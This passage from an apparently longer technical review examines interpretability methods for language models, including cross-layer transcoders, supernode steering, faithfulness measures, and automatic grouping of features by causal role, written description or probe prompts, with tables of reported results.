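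Ameisen and colleagues therefore treat only the knock-on effects as informative. If feature A excites feature B, B excites feature C, and C raises the logit for some token, then inhibiting A will automatically inhibit B. The test is whether C and the logit also fall, because that depends on how the original model's MLP layers respond. In the acronym experiment, the weakening of "say D_" after "Digital" is suppressed is weak evidence, and the effect on the final output is stronger evidence to the extent that it passes through the intermediate groups.

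Fixing the attention patterns also limits what the test can detect. The word "National" has minimal influence in the acronym graph, and Ameisen and colleagues suggest that it acts mainly by changing the attention patterns. Constrained patching holds these patterns fixed, so it cannot test this suggestion.

The choice of layers also makes the results look stronger. For each supernode in the acronym experiment, Ameisen and colleagues tried different end layers and reported the range that suppressed the output most, which overstates the typical effect. Fixing the range in advance, or steering random groups of the same size over the same set of ranges, would show how much of the effect is specific to the supernode.

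The size of a steering effect may depend more on the transcoder than on the model. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) took several open models, each with an openly available cross-layer transcoder (CLT), and used a fixed protocol to steer them towards a different rhyme word in a poem. It measured the ratio of the new word's probability with steering to its probability without. The best ratio varied by more than six orders of magnitude across the CLTs, and the ordering followed the transcoder rather than the model. With two CLTs published by mntss, the ratio was between about 10⁵ and 10⁷, and the new word reached a probability of 0.48 to 0.85. With BlueLightAI's production CLTs, the ratio was between 3.8 and 157, and the probability never exceeded 0.000005.

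Steering can also multiply a word's probability many times over and still leave it low. In the same study, steering with one development CLT multiplied the probability of the new word by 33,860 but raised it only to 0.009, because it started below one in a million. *Planning or Improvisation?* recommends reporting the absolute probability and the baseline, together with a check of the model's behaviour. The paper also implies that a failed steering experiment with one transcoder is weak evidence that the model lacks the mechanism.

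### Whether the diagram is sufficient

Suppressing a group can show that its features contribute to the answer, but not that the groups in the diagram are enough to produce it. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately did not measure whether their simplified diagrams are sufficient. Their diagrams often omit necessary but "boring" parts, such as features that recognise a prompt as a maths problem. They suggest that a more principled way to choose what to omit would be to compare families of similar prompts and leave out the features present in all of them.

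Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026), in *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)*, measured how much of a model's behavior a small set of CLT features can explain. They used a standard task in which the model has to complete a sentence with the right name. For example, after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model has to answer "Mary" rather than "John". They kept a fixed number of feature occurrences on each prompt, where an occurrence is a feature at one token position, and measured how much of the model's preference for the right name remained. A score of 1 means that the selected features fully reproduce the preference, and 0 means that they do no better than a corrupted prompt.

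| Feature occurrences kept | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| 200 | 0.43 | 0.55 |

These are the average scores of a selection method that accounts for interactions between features. The scores for Gemma varied widely between prompts, with standard deviations of 0.40 to 0.46. Chen and colleagues call the measure "faithfulness", but in Ameisen and colleagues' terms it measures sufficiency, because it compares outputs rather than responses to interventions.

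By comparison, Hanna and colleagues' Dallas diagram for Gemma-2 2B contains 26 nodes. The table covers different tasks, so it does not give the sufficiency of that diagram, but it makes it unlikely that a diagram of this size would usually reproduce most of a model's behaviour on its own. Such a diagram can still accurately describe one part of the mechanism.

### Measuring mechanistic faithfulness

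Mechanistic faithfulness is the degree to which a replacement model computes its outputs in the same way as the original model. Matching the original's outputs is not enough to establish it, because a local replacement model matches them exactly by construction on the prompt it was built for, whatever mechanism its features represent.

Studies nevertheless often report agreement between outputs. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) found that a replacement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters produced the same most likely token as the original in 98.7% of cases. The paper concluded from this that transcoder quality did not explain why certain circuits were absent from the model. The result makes a gross failure of reconstruction unlikely, but the transcoders could still have produced the same tokens through a different mechanism. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) describes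 an open library for intervening on whole clusters of features and reports a completeness score of about 0.95 for its graphs. That score reflects the size of the reconstruction errors and does not test for a shared mechanism either.

Ameisen and colleagues compared responses to interventions instead. In one experiment, they took the graphs of 20 prompts and ablated each feature in turn by setting its activation to zero. They patched the layer at which the feature reads its input and the next two layers. For each pair of features, they compared the source's influence on the target in the graph, summed over all paths, with the relative change in the target's activation. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.72, so pairs with a stronger connection in the graph tended to have a stronger effect in the original model.

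The comparison used only the absolute size of each change, because the graph's influence scores have no sign. It doesn't show how often the graph correctly predicted whether a feature would rise or fall. In addition, some of the pairs were connected directly within the patched layers, where agreement is nearly automatic, so the correlation for knock-on effects alone would probably be lower.

A related experiment on 20 prompts measured how much removing each feature changed the model's output. The feature's influence score, which includes indirect paths, predicted this change best, followed by its direct edges to the output and then the size of its activation.

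A broader test compared the whole local replacement model with the original model. Ameisen and colleagues made the same small change to both models at a single token, then calculated each model's response by subtracting the unperturbed activations at each later layer. They compared the responses by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. One layer after the intervention, the similarity was about 0.8 and the normalized squared error was about 0.4. For the largest CLT of the 18-layer model, the similarity was between about 0.6 and 0.8 across different kinds of perturbation and starting layers.

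A similarity of 0.8 still leaves a considerable error. If the original model's response has length 1, even the best scaling of the replacement model's response leaves an error of length 0.6, or a squared error of 0.36. The measured value of 0.4 is close to this minimum, which suggests that at this distance the replacement model's error is mostly in direction rather than size.

The errors compounded over later layers, as the two responses gradually drifted apart in direction and could diverge catastrophically in size. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that frozen normalization causes much of the error in size, because only the original model rescales its residual stream after a perturbation. Larger dictionaries were slightly less faithful in direction and had worse errors in size. Per-layer transcoders scored about the same on direction. Their squared error was smaller after one layer, but with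 the largest dictionaries their errors accumulated slightly faster.

Work on image models points to a similar problem. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that replacing only the late MLP layers of a vision transformer kept its performance close to the original's, but extending the replacement to all layers and all parts of the image degraded it. This experiment measured outputs, so it supports the finding that reconstruction errors compound but does not independently confirm the figures for perturbations.

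*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) describes a check that could help identify where such errors arise. It evaluates transcoders in three ways: by replacing one MLP layer at a time, by replacing all of them while each encoder reads the original model's activations, and by replacing all of them while each encoder reads activations that contain errors from earlier transcoders. A perfectly faithful set of transcoders would score similarly in all three. A large gap would show that accurate reconstruction depends on inputs that the replacement model cannot produce. Similar scores would be necessary for faithfulness but would not prove it, because the check compares outputs.

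### Why groups are more predictable than single features

The poor predictions many layers after an intervention seem to conflict with the case studies, in which suppressing a supernode usually had the expected effect. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this tension and call the validation in their case studies "very coarse". They typically changed several features at once and checked only whether other supernodes and the output moved in the right direction.

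Adding up the activations of a group of features can hide large errors in the predictions for individual features. In an invented example, the graph predicts that an intervention will reduce the activation of each of four features by 1.0, and the actual reductions are 1.7, 0.4, 1.5 and 0.4. Every individual prediction is off by at least 0.5, but the predicted total of 4.0 is correct.

If two features are redundant, removing one may have little effect because the other carries much the same information, while removing both has a large effect. Chen and colleagues measured the interaction between two features by subtracting their separate effects from their joint effect. For example, if each feature alone accounts for 0.1 of the behaviour and the pair accounts for 0.5, the remaining 0.3 comes from the combination. They found that individually weak features can matter jointly and that CLTs are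 highly robust to the removal of single features.

This robustness made it hard to select features by testing them one at a time. In Gemma-2-2B, selecting 200 feature occurrences this way instead of 50 reduced the difference between the selected features' output and the original output only from 0.81 to 0.76. With a method that estimated each feature's effect from gradients, the difference fell from 0.91 to 0.52. Steering a supernode avoids part of the problem because it suppresses many redundant features together.

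A supernode test also depends less on the accuracy of the replacement model. The original model carries out the computation after the intervention, so errors in the replacement model do not accumulate in the result. The replacement model only supplies the features to change and a prediction of which groups should weaken. That prediction can be correct even if the graph has the wrong connection strengths or is missing some steps. A successful test of the "Digital" group is therefore good evidence that those features help produce the "D" in "DAG", but weaker evidence for the exact path through the diagram.

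Researchers can check the features themselves on a task whose mechanism is already known. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* applied a CLT to GPT-2 Small on prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Hanna, Liu and Variengien had already found neurons in this model that suppress years before the starting year and promote later ones. Goodfire built a graph for the 1711 prompt, without supernodes, then measured the effects of its most influential features on about 100 prompts with different starting years.

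The CLT features were interpretable and relevant to the task, but they did not reproduce the neurons' behaviour. The feature ranked highest as an input to one of the predicted years promoted large numbers regardless of the starting year, so it could promote 62 even when the starting year was 1790. Another feature affected the output only when the starting year was between 1706 and 1714. Goodfire suggest that the first feature's effect may look different in isolation than in combination with others. Together, such features might still compute "greater than" correctly on the 1711 prompt, but a successful steering test on that prompt would not show that they also do so for 1790.

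## Automatic grouping by causal role

Ameisen and colleagues tried clustering features by their decoder vectors and by the graph's adjacency matrix (the table of all its edges), but this did not produce all the groupings they needed. They do not explain why, but one likely reason is that each captures only part of a feature's role. A decoder vector shows what a feature writes but not what activates it, and the adjacency matrix contains only direct connections.

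In the idealised chain of seven Copenhagen features, for example, no two features share a direct input, so comparing their incoming edges would show no overlap. But tracing all seven activations back to the prompt would lead to the token "Copenhagen".

*ADAG* (April 2026) traces features back to the prompt and forward to the output, and groups them together if the same input tokens drive them and they have the same effects on the outputs. The paper is by the same four researchers as Arora and colleagues' study of neuron circuits, which ended with a call for principled ways to cluster neurons. Its experiments also use the MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct instead of transcoder features, although the method works with either.

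### Attribution profiles

The method describes each neuron on each prompt by two lists of numbers, which together form its attribution profile:

input attribution to token i = xᵢ · ∂m/∂xᵢ

output contribution to logit j = m · ∂yⱼ/∂m

Here m is the neuron's activation, xᵢ is the embedding of token i, and yⱼ is the logit of a possible next token. The input attribution estimates how much of the activation comes from each prompt token, and the output contribution estimates how much of each logit comes from the neuron. The experiments use the five tokens with the highest logits as outputs.

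The derivatives come from a linearised version of the model. This version resembles the local replacement model but also treats the neurons' own nonlinearities as constant multipliers. It changes only how derivatives are calculated, not the model's activations or outputs. Another rule halves the derivative wherever the model multiplies two computed values, which keeps the contributions from adding up to more than the total.

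The profile can match features along a chain because, unlike an edge in the graph, it includes effects that pass through other neurons.

*ADAG* argues that the usual evidence for labelling features by hand has a "locality bias", because it assumes that a feature's behaviour at its own token is enough to describe it. To test this, the researchers took 128 random neurons from each layer and traced their strongest activations back to earlier tokens. The eight preceding tokens explained the activations well only in the first three layers. Neurons also affected outputs at later positions. In more than half of the cases, the layer-0 neuron that contributed most to a predicted token came before the position where the model made the prediction.

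The profiles leave out the marker at the start of every text. In later layers, most of the input attribution goes to this marker, probably because attention heads often attend to it when they have little else to move. Including it would make many late neurons look alike for a reason unrelated to the prompt. But without it, the profiles of these neurons describe only the smaller part of their input.

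### Comparing two neurons

The method calculates the similarity of two neurons in three steps:

1. On each prompt, it takes the cosine similarity of their input attributions, a, and of their output contributions, b.
2. It replaces negative values of a and b with 0 and takes the harmonic mean, 2ab / (a + b).
3. It averages the result over all prompts on which both neurons are part of the traced circuit. If there is no such prompt, the similarity is 0.

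Suppose that two neurons have these profiles on the Dallas question (invented numbers):

| | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution to "Dallas" | 4 | 3 |
| Attribution to "state" | 3 | 4 |
| Contribution to "Austin" | 3 | −1 |
| Contribution to "Texas" | −1 | 3 |

The two features have nearly the same inputs, with a cosine of (4·3 + 3·4) / (5·5) = 0.96, but their outputs conflict, with a cosine of (−3 − 3) / (√10·√10) = −0.6. The plain mean of the two cosines is 0.18, a weak similarity. The harmonic mean is computed after replacing the negative cosine with 0, which gives 2 · 0.96 · 0 / (0.96 + 0) = 0.

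Neurons A and B should not be in the same group. Neuron A favours "Austin" and neuron B favours "Texas", but together they add 2 to each logit. Removing both would lower the two logits equally and leave the choice between the answers unchanged. A researcher who steered the group might conclude that neither neuron affects that choice.

Spectral clustering, the next stage of the method, cannot use negative similarities, so a plain mean also needs an adjustment, and *ADAG* tested two. The first replaces negative means with 0, which would leave this pair at 0.18 and exclude it only if the outputs were almost exactly opposite. The second rescales the mean S to (S + 1)/2, which would give this pair 0.59. Two unrelated neurons with cosines of 0 would get 0.5, so the conflicting pair would count as more alike than the unrelated one.

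The harmonic mean is also stricter than a plain mean with neurons that do not conflict. For cosines of 0.9 and 0.1, it gives 0.18 instead of 0.5. Two neurons therefore need both similar inputs and similar outputs to score highly.

The averaging step does not account for how many prompts two neurons share. A pair that scores 0.8 on its only shared prompt ranks above a pair that averages 0.6 over 50 prompts, even though the evidence for the second pair is much stronger. The cosine also does not reflect the size of the effects, so a neuron that barely influences the answer can match one that largely determines it.

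### From similarities to groups

Spectral clustering treats the similarities as the strengths of links in a network and looks for sets of neurons with strong links inside the set and weak links to the rest. If S is the matrix of similarities and D is a diagonal matrix with each neuron's total similarity to all others, the method computes the normalised Laplacian

L = I − D^(−1/2) S D^(−1/2)

It then takes the eigenvectors of L with the k smallest eigenvalues, where k is the number of groups the researcher wants. Each neuron has one entry in each eigenvector, and these k numbers are its coordinates. If the network consisted of k sets with no links between them, L would have exactly k eigenvalues equal to 0, and the coordinates would separate the sets cleanly. A real network has links between the sets, so the eigenvalues are only small and the separation is imperfect.

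Finally, k-means clustering groups the neurons by their coordinates. It places k centres, assigns each neuron to the nearest one, and moves each centre to the average position of its neurons. It repeats these last two steps until the assignments stop changing.

Automatic grouping puts each neuron in exactly one group, even if the neuron has two roles. A researcher grouping by hand could place that neuron differently in different graphs. But the automatic groups apply to the whole set of prompts, so a researcher can remove the same group on the Dallas question and on a question about another state.

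### How well the clustering works

Because earlier grouping was manual, there was no agreed measure of a good supernode. *ADAG* proposes three criteria, based on how its researchers expect people to use the groups:

- **Balance:** no single group should contain most of the neurons. The measure is the standard deviation of the group sizes divided by their mean, and lower is better.
- **Cohesion:** neurons should be more like the others in their group than like neurons elsewhere. The measure is the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1, and higher is better.
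- **Agreement of effects:** a group should not contain neurons with opposing effects. The measure is the share of pairs within groups whose contributions have opposite signs on every output, and lower is better.

The researchers compared nine methods on questions about state capitals. The table gives results for six of them, first with 16 groups and then with 64.

| Method | Imbalance | Silhouette | Opposing pairs |
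|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonic mean, normalised Laplacian | 0.34 / 0.39 | 0.07 / 0.19 | 0.1% / 0.0% |
| Plain mean with negatives set to 0, normalised | 0.25 / 0.40 | −0.10 / 0.14 | 1.3% / 0.5% |
| Rescaled plain mean, normalised | 0.47 / 0.54 | 0.09 / 0.04 | 0.2% / 1.5% |
| Harmonic mean, unnormalised Laplacian | 1.91 / 3.05 | 0.09 / 0.20 | 1.3% / 11.7% |
| Plain mean with negatives set to 0, unnormalised | 1.79 / 2.04 | 0.09 / 0.27 | 0.5% / 5.2% |
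| k-means on the joined profiles | 2.97 / 4.16 | −0.06 / 0.02 | 14.4% / 10.3% |

Ordinary k-means, run on the two profiles joined into one list, did badly on all three measures. An imbalance of 4.16 with 64 groups means the largest group held between a quarter and just over half of all the neurons. The opposing pairs probably arose because the joined list had many more entries for prompt tokens than for the five outputs, so similar inputs could outweigh conflicting outputs.

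The harmonic mean accounts for only part of the improvement. With the unnormalised Laplacian, it left 11.7% opposing pairs at 64 groups, more than k-means did. A similarity of 0 removes the direct link between two conflicting neurons, but other neurons can still connect them. In the invented example, a third neuron that raised "Austin" and "Texas" equally would have an output cosine of about 0.45 with both A and B. Normalisation reduces the influence of neurons with many strong links, and the results suggest that normalisation matters at least as much as the choice of mean.

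Measuring the share of opposing pairs also favours the harmonic mean, which the researchers chose partly to keep such pairs apart. The low share shows that the method works as designed, but it is not independent evidence that the groups match the functional divisions within the model.

The silhouette scores are more direct evidence on that question, and they are low. The score compares a neuron's average distance to its own group with its average distance to the nearest other group. A score of 0.19 means that a typical neuron is only about 19% closer to its own group, and 0.07 means 7%. If the neurons fell into distinct types, the scores would be much nearer to 1. Neurons' roles therefore seem to vary gradually, and many neurons near a boundary could be placed in either group. This supports Ameisen and colleagues' description of grouping as subjective, since a different method or number of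 groups could move the boundaries with little loss.

The groups can still be useful despite their low scores. A low average can include a few compact groups among many loose ones, and a loose group can still have a consistent effect on the output. But a neuron's membership in a group is weak evidence that it does what the label describes.

### Naming the groups

After clustering, the method averages the profiles within each group and has language models describe them. A version of Llama 8B trained for this task describes the inputs, using the prompts with the most important tokens highlighted. Another model then predicts how strongly each token drives the group, using only the description and the prompts. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and true values. Claude Haiku 4.5 describes the outputs and tests those descriptions in a similar way, by predicting how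 much the group raises or lowers each possible answer.

The researchers compared these descriptions with human ones for eight hand-selected groups from the Dallas question. Six were Arora and colleagues' groups, and the other two were "location" and "say a location". An expert described each group from the same examples that the models were given.

| | Human expert | Language model |
|---|---|---|
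| Inputs, mean score | 0.779 | 0.774 |
| Outputs, mean score | 0.648 | 0.812 |

Overall, the model matched the expert on inputs and did considerably better on outputs, but the results varied between groups. For the inputs of "say Austin", the expert scored 0.665 and the model 0.437, while for the outputs of "state", the expert scored 0.477 and the model 0.810.

The comparison favours the model because the researchers had it write 20 descriptions for each group and kept the highest-scoring one. In a separate test on inputs, raising the number of attempts from 5 to 20 improved the scores substantially, so part of the model's result comes from having many tries. The same model also served as the tester for outputs, and it may work better with its own phrasing than with a person's. The scores are good evidence that automatic descriptions can be informative, but weaker evidence that they are better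 than an expert's.

Claude Opus 4.6 then condenses each pair of descriptions into a label of one to three words, adding "not" for groups that suppress outputs. These labels can be misleading. The input description of the group labelled "Dallas Texas" lists "hard drinks" and "visited" among its examples of locations. Another group is labelled "Los Angeles California" in the paper's steering results but "state tokens" in its list of descriptions. These two labels would lead a reader to different conclusions about whether the group matters for other states.

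### Removing groups on the capitals questions

*ADAG* applied the full method to Arora and colleagues' set of 50 questions about state capitals, using 64 groups. On the Dallas question, 25 of the groups were in the circuit. The researchers set the activations of one group at a time to zero and recorded the model's next-token probabilities. With no group set to zero, the model gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%.

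| Group removed | "Austin" | Other answers |
|---|---|---|
| "capital city first token" | below 0.2% | "Texas" 93.4%, "Oklahoma" 3.2% |
| "Dallas Texas" | 52.7% | "Oklahoma" 22.1%, "Atlanta" 11.8% |
| "capital city initiation" | 87.9% | "Texas" 9.3% |
| "not[southern capitals]" | 98.4% | "Texas" 1.2% |

Removing any of the other 21 groups left "Austin" between 94.1% and 96.9%.

The two largest effects fit the hand-drawn circuit. Without the capital group, the model still identifies the state but names it instead of its capital. Without the "Dallas Texas" group, the model's main answers besides "Austin" are the capitals of other southern states, "Atlanta" and "Oklahoma" (probably the start of "Oklahoma City"). "Austin" is still the most likely answer, so either neurons outside the group also carry information about Texas, or the model partly relies on a shortcut that bypasses it.

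These experiments set activations to zero, a milder intervention than the negative steering that Ameisen and colleagues often needed. They also do not depend on the linearised model, because the researchers ran them in the original model.

The capital group's effect does not show that all its members belong in it. Arora and colleagues had already found a single neuron that could switch the top answer from the capital to the state in most of the 50 questions. This neuron was described as responding to the word "is" in statements about state capitals. If the capital group contains it, that one neuron might produce most of the group's effect.

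Removing the same capital group had a similar effect on two other questions. When the correct answer was Sacramento, it raised the probability of "California" to 87.1%. When the correct answer was Atlanta, it raised "Georgia" to 96.5%, although "Georgia" seems to have been the model's top answer already, since removing seemingly irrelevant groups left it at around 63%. On the Atlanta question, removing a group labelled "state name bias" made "Atlanta" the most likely answer, at 43.6%. Removing the groups for individual states had less consistent effects. Removing "Georgia Savannah" cut "Atlanta" from about a third to 5.5%, but removing "Los Angeles California" left "Sacramento" at 89.1%.

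In a larger model, Qwen3 32B, fewer groups mattered on the Dallas question. Removing either of two groups reduced "Austin" from nearly 100% to below 3%, while removing any of the other 14 left it above 99%. One of the two important groups was labeled "Sacramento S-capitals", which suggests no connection with Texas, though the paper treats it as a broad group for capitals. Steering showed that this group was important, but someone relying on the labels would probably have overlooked it.

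### One group for two steps

The automatic grouping does not recover the intermediate step in the Dallas question. Arora and colleagues' hand-made circuit had separate groups for "Dallas" and "Texas", but the automatic one has a single "Dallas Texas" group. This outcome is likely given how the method defines a role. A "Dallas" neuron and the "Texas" neuron it activates both trace back to the token "Dallas", and both ultimately raise "Austin". Their profiles record the start and end of the path but not the neurons' order along it. Comparing these profiles lets the method merge seven copies of a Copenhagen signal, but it also leads the method to merge two different steps of reasoning.

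A question about Houston could distinguish the two neurons, because it would activate the "Texas" neuron but not the "Dallas" one. But the similarity score ignores every prompt on which either neuron is missing, including this one. Lowering the score for neurons that appear separately might help, but it would also split up narrow features that do the same job in different contexts.

The hand-made division was not clear-cut either. Two neurons it assigned to "Dallas" had the automatic descriptions "primarily Houston" and "various Texas locations". *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs* groups features by descriptions of their meaning, and *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* groups them by their responses to specially written prompts. These methods might distinguish a city from its state where profiles cannot.

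### Human choices that remain

*ADAG* reports that its result on the Dallas question was obtained "without any human needed in the loop at all". This is true of the steps from tracing to labelling, but people still make several choices that shape the groups.

The most important choice is the number of groups. The researchers set it by hand, using 20 for a study of prompts that elicit harmful medical advice, 64 for the capitals and 256 for two-digit addition. The silhouette score rose from 0.07 with 16 groups to 0.19 with 64, but two values are too few to tell where it would peak. One of the 64 groups is labeled "Nebraska Kentucky" and promotes the names of both states. The two states have no obvious connection, and more groups might have separated them.

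Using more groups also makes each group's effect harder to detect, because it splits up neurons that work together. In the addition experiment, the researchers removed or doubled each group in the circuit for 18 + 24. None of these changes altered the top answer, and the probability of 42 never fell below 70%. Several parallel mechanisms may produce the sum, or the 256 groups may have split one mechanism into pieces too small to matter alone. Removing several groups together could help distinguish these explanations.

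People also decide which neurons enter the analysis. Arora and colleagues kept a neuron only if it accounted for at least 0.5% of the sum of the five highest logits. Before clustering begins, this threshold can remove many neurons that are individually weak but have a joint effect. They also excluded 12 neurons from their circuits by hand.

The choice of prompts also affects the result, because the score averages over them. Tracing is fast enough to cover large sets, and the 10,000 addition prompts took about six hours on four graphics processors. But the 50 capitals questions all use the same wording, so two neurons that behave alike on all of them may differ on other text. For example, one might respond to state capitals and the other to any seat of government. Questions about national capitals could separate them, but someone would first have to suspect the difference and write those questions.

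## Automatic grouping by meaning

Grouping by causal role merged the "Dallas" and "Texas" neurons in the Dallas question, although some are about a city and others about a state. Two automatic methods group features by meaning instead. *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs* groups two features if their written descriptions name the same concept in the same role. Probe prompting (November 2025) groups them if they respond alike to a few test prompts about the concept. Neither criterion depends on how a feature affects the answer on the prompt under study.

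### Grouping from written descriptions

The description method uses a language model, GPT-5 mini, as the annotator. The main experiments apply it to graphs of Gemma-2-2B with per-layer transcoder features. It works in four steps:

1. For each feature, the annotator receives the texts on which the feature is most active, the output tokens it promotes or suppresses, and the prompt. It writes a label of one to five words and a short elaboration. The texts count as the main evidence, and the output tokens count only if they show a clear pattern.
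2. The annotator sorts the 50 features with the most influence on the output into named groups.
3. It assigns the remaining features in batches of 50, either to an existing group or to "Ungrouped". It may create a new group at this stage, but only rarely.
4. It reviews the result, renames unclear groups, moves misplaced features and dissolves groups that have no connection to the prompt or the answer.

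On the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", the descriptions included "Texas (state)", "say capital city" and "capital (economics)". The last describes a feature that is active in texts about loans and capital markets.

The annotator's instructions contain fixed rules for cases that a person would settle by judgement. Weak or isolated features stay ungrouped, as do features for grammar and sentence structure. Features for a concept, for saying it and for suppressing it always go into three separate groups, such as "Texas", "say Texas" and "suppress Texas". Features for an irrelevant sense of a word go into a fallback group, such as "capital (general)" for the financial sense. The annotator keeps groups for competing answers, such as neighbouring states, because they may help explain the model's choice.

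These rules make the groups more uniform, but they also reflect a judgement about what matters. Hanna and colleagues' hand-made Dallas graph has a group called "preposition followed by place name". The grammar rule would probably break up this group, even if its features help the model predict that a place name comes next.

### Scores against human groups

*LLMs can annotate attribution graphs* compared the groups with human ones on 15 graphs that Hanna and colleagues had annotated by hand. Each group was tested in two ways using a language model. In Feature Detection, the model was given the group's name and ten feature descriptions and had to pick the one that belonged to the group, so guessing would score 10%. In Text Detection, it was given ten text excerpts and had to pick the five that had activated the group's features, so guessing would score 50%.

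| Grouping | Feature Detection | Text Detection | Features per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random baseline | 22.1% | 54.7% | – |
| Human | 66.6% | 81.8% | 4.9 |
| Automatic, 50 most influential features | 80.8% | 81.7% | 4.0 |
| Automatic, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% | 26.4 |

The automatic groups' large lead in Feature Detection is partly due to the annotator having formed them by reading these same descriptions, whereas people formed their groups by inspecting the features. Text Detection uses the raw excerpts, so it is a fairer test, and the human and automatic groups score about equally on it. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, the human groups were slightly ahead, at 72.0% against 70.9%. The results support the paper's claim that the automatic groups are as interpretable as human ones, but not a claim that they are better.

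The fourth step added little. Without it, the scores for all features were 92.3% and 82.1%.

The paper concludes that these scores measure whether a group is coherent, not whether it reveals meaningful structure. The researchers ran the method on about 200 addition prompts, which produced 1,885 groups, and had a language model classify the groups' names. About 65% of the groups were named after symbols in the prompt, such as a digit or the plus sign, and 29% after numbers to be output. Only 12 groups had names that described a step in the calculation. Yet on 20 of these graphs, the groups scored 87% in Feature Detection and 70% in Text Detection.

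### Finding the intermediate step

The method does better when the intermediate step is a named concept. The researchers wrote 100 prompts asking for the capital of the state or country that contains a given place, half about American states and half about other countries. In 97 of the 100 graphs, the method produced a group for the state or country that the prompt doesn't name, such as a "Vermont" group for "The capital of the state containing Burlington is".

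A group counted as the intermediate step if its label contained the name of the state or country, even if the label began with "say". On the Dallas prompt, a "say Texas" group would therefore count, although such features favour the wrong answer. The figure of 97 shows that features related to the right state are almost always present in the graph, but not that they lead to the capital in every case.

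The annotator might also have guessed the state, because it sees the prompt and the model's most likely answers. It is instructed not to guess and to base names on the feature descriptions. A comparison with raw MLP neurons offers some evidence that it complied. On the Burlington prompt, the same procedure applied to neurons produced no "Vermont" group, although the annotator had the same opportunity to guess, so the difference must come from the descriptions, at least on this prompt.

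The neuron graphs were harder to group. Across the 100 prompts, the annotator grouped 60.2% of transcoder features but only 21.6% of neurons. This suggests that many neurons have no single meaning that a short description can capture, a problem that limits this method more than it limits *ADAG*'s attribution profiles.

### Searching for interesting graphs

Once grouping no longer takes hours of human work, researchers can look at graphs without knowing in advance which prompts are interesting. *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs* tried this with 1,000 prompts from Wikipedia that end mid-sentence, up from 200 in the ICML version. Half of the prompts were a single unfinished sentence, and the rest had a complete sentence before the unfinished one.

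Several filters removed uninformative prompts. Gemma's most likely token had to be the true next word, with a probability of at most 0.8, so that the completion was neither wrong nor trivial. The next word could not be a function word, and no Wikipedia article could supply more than five prompts.

A language model then scored each annotated graph from 1 to 10 on five qualities, including a hidden intermediate concept, competing answers computed in parallel, and a mechanism that a knowledgeable person would not expect. It was told to score the mechanism and ignore how interesting the topic was.

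The judge receives the groups and descriptions of the most influential features, but its template has no separate field for the connections between groups. A high score for a chain of reasoning therefore depends largely on whether the names look like steps in a chain. The paper presents the exercise as a proof of concept for choosing graphs for human review, and the scores are suitable for that.

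### Probe prompting

A feature's description comes from a large body of text, so it can miss what the feature does on a particular kind of prompt. In *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo measure each feature on new prompts written for the task. They start with a graph of Gemma-2-2B-it, a version of Gemma-2-2B trained to follow instructions, and keep the features that account for 95% of the total influence, usually 200 to 700.

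A language model predicts which concepts will appear in the graph, lists them, and writes four or five probe prompts about them, worded much like the original prompt. For the question about the state containing Wilmington, the probes include "The capital city of Delaware is Dover" and "A state in the United States is Delaware". Others describe a capital city or the relation "containing" without naming any place.

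The method runs each probe through the model and records how strongly every feature responds at each token. It summarises the responses with a few statistics:

- Peak consistency is the share of probes in which the feature's strongest response falls on its most common peak token.
- The number of distinct peaks counts the different tokens on which the strongest response falls.
- The function-word score compares the strongest response to function words, such as "is" and "the", with the strongest response to content words. It is 100 · (function − content) / overall maximum.
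- Sparsity is (peak − mean) / peak, so a feature that responds strongly to one token scores near 1 and a feature that responds evenly to all of them scores near 0. The method takes the median over the probes.

Suppose a feature's strongest response is 20, on "is", and its strongest response to a content word is 5 (invented numbers). Its function-word score is 100 · (20 − 5) / 20 = 75. This score suggests that the feature prepares the next word instead of representing a word already in the text.

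The method then applies four rules in order and assigns the role of the first rule that fits:

| Role | Rule |
|---|---|
| Detector for one word | Peak consistency of at least 0.80, with a single peak token |
| "Say X" | Function-word score of at least 50, peaks on function words with a confidence of at least 0.90, and layer 7 or later |
| Relationship | Median sparsity below 0.45 |
| Concept | Layer 3 or earlier, or mostly peaks on content words, or a function-word score below 50 |

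The method excludes features that fit none of the rules. It names a detector after the word it responds to, and a "say X" feature after a content word within seven tokens of its peak. It then groups features with the same role and name into a supernode, leaving out any feature whose role or name is stable on fewer than 60% of the probes.

Measuring responses directly makes each assignment easy to check, but no rule tests what a "say X" feature does to the output. A feature that peaks on "is" before "Austin" is named "Say (Austin)" whether it raises, lowers or doesn't affect the logit for "Austin". The name can also be too narrow. When Birardi and Paulo compared the Dallas graph with one for Oakland, the names of 15 features changed from "Say (Austin)" to "Say (Sacramento)". These features were active before both answers, so "say a capital" might have described them better.

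### Testing the groups by swapping answers

Birardi and Paulo tested the labels by trying to replace one answer with another. On the prompt about the state containing Fort Wayne, for example, they multiplied the features in the Indiana and Indianapolis groups by −2 and amplified the groups for Minnesota and Saint Paul by 20. The model's answer changed from "Indianapolis" to "St", the start of "St. Paul". They let the attention patterns change, although these were frozen in the original graphs.

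The swaps covered four domains: state capitals, book authors, company founders and painters' first names. The total number of interventions is 45,596 in the abstract but 44,596 in the appendix. A swap counted as successful if the new answer appeared in the model's continuation. The text checks were lenient and accepted a single distinctive word of the answer.

For comparison, they repeated each swap with random sets of features. Each random set had as many features in each layer as the labelled set but contained no members of the labelled groups. The table gives success rates for the standard intervention and for the best attempt on each pair after varying the groups and the strength.

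| Domain | Pairs | Labelled, standard | Random, standard | Labelled, best | Random, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 2,450 | 31.4% | 4.6% | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Books | 90 | 6.7% | 0.0% | 77.8% | 0.0% |
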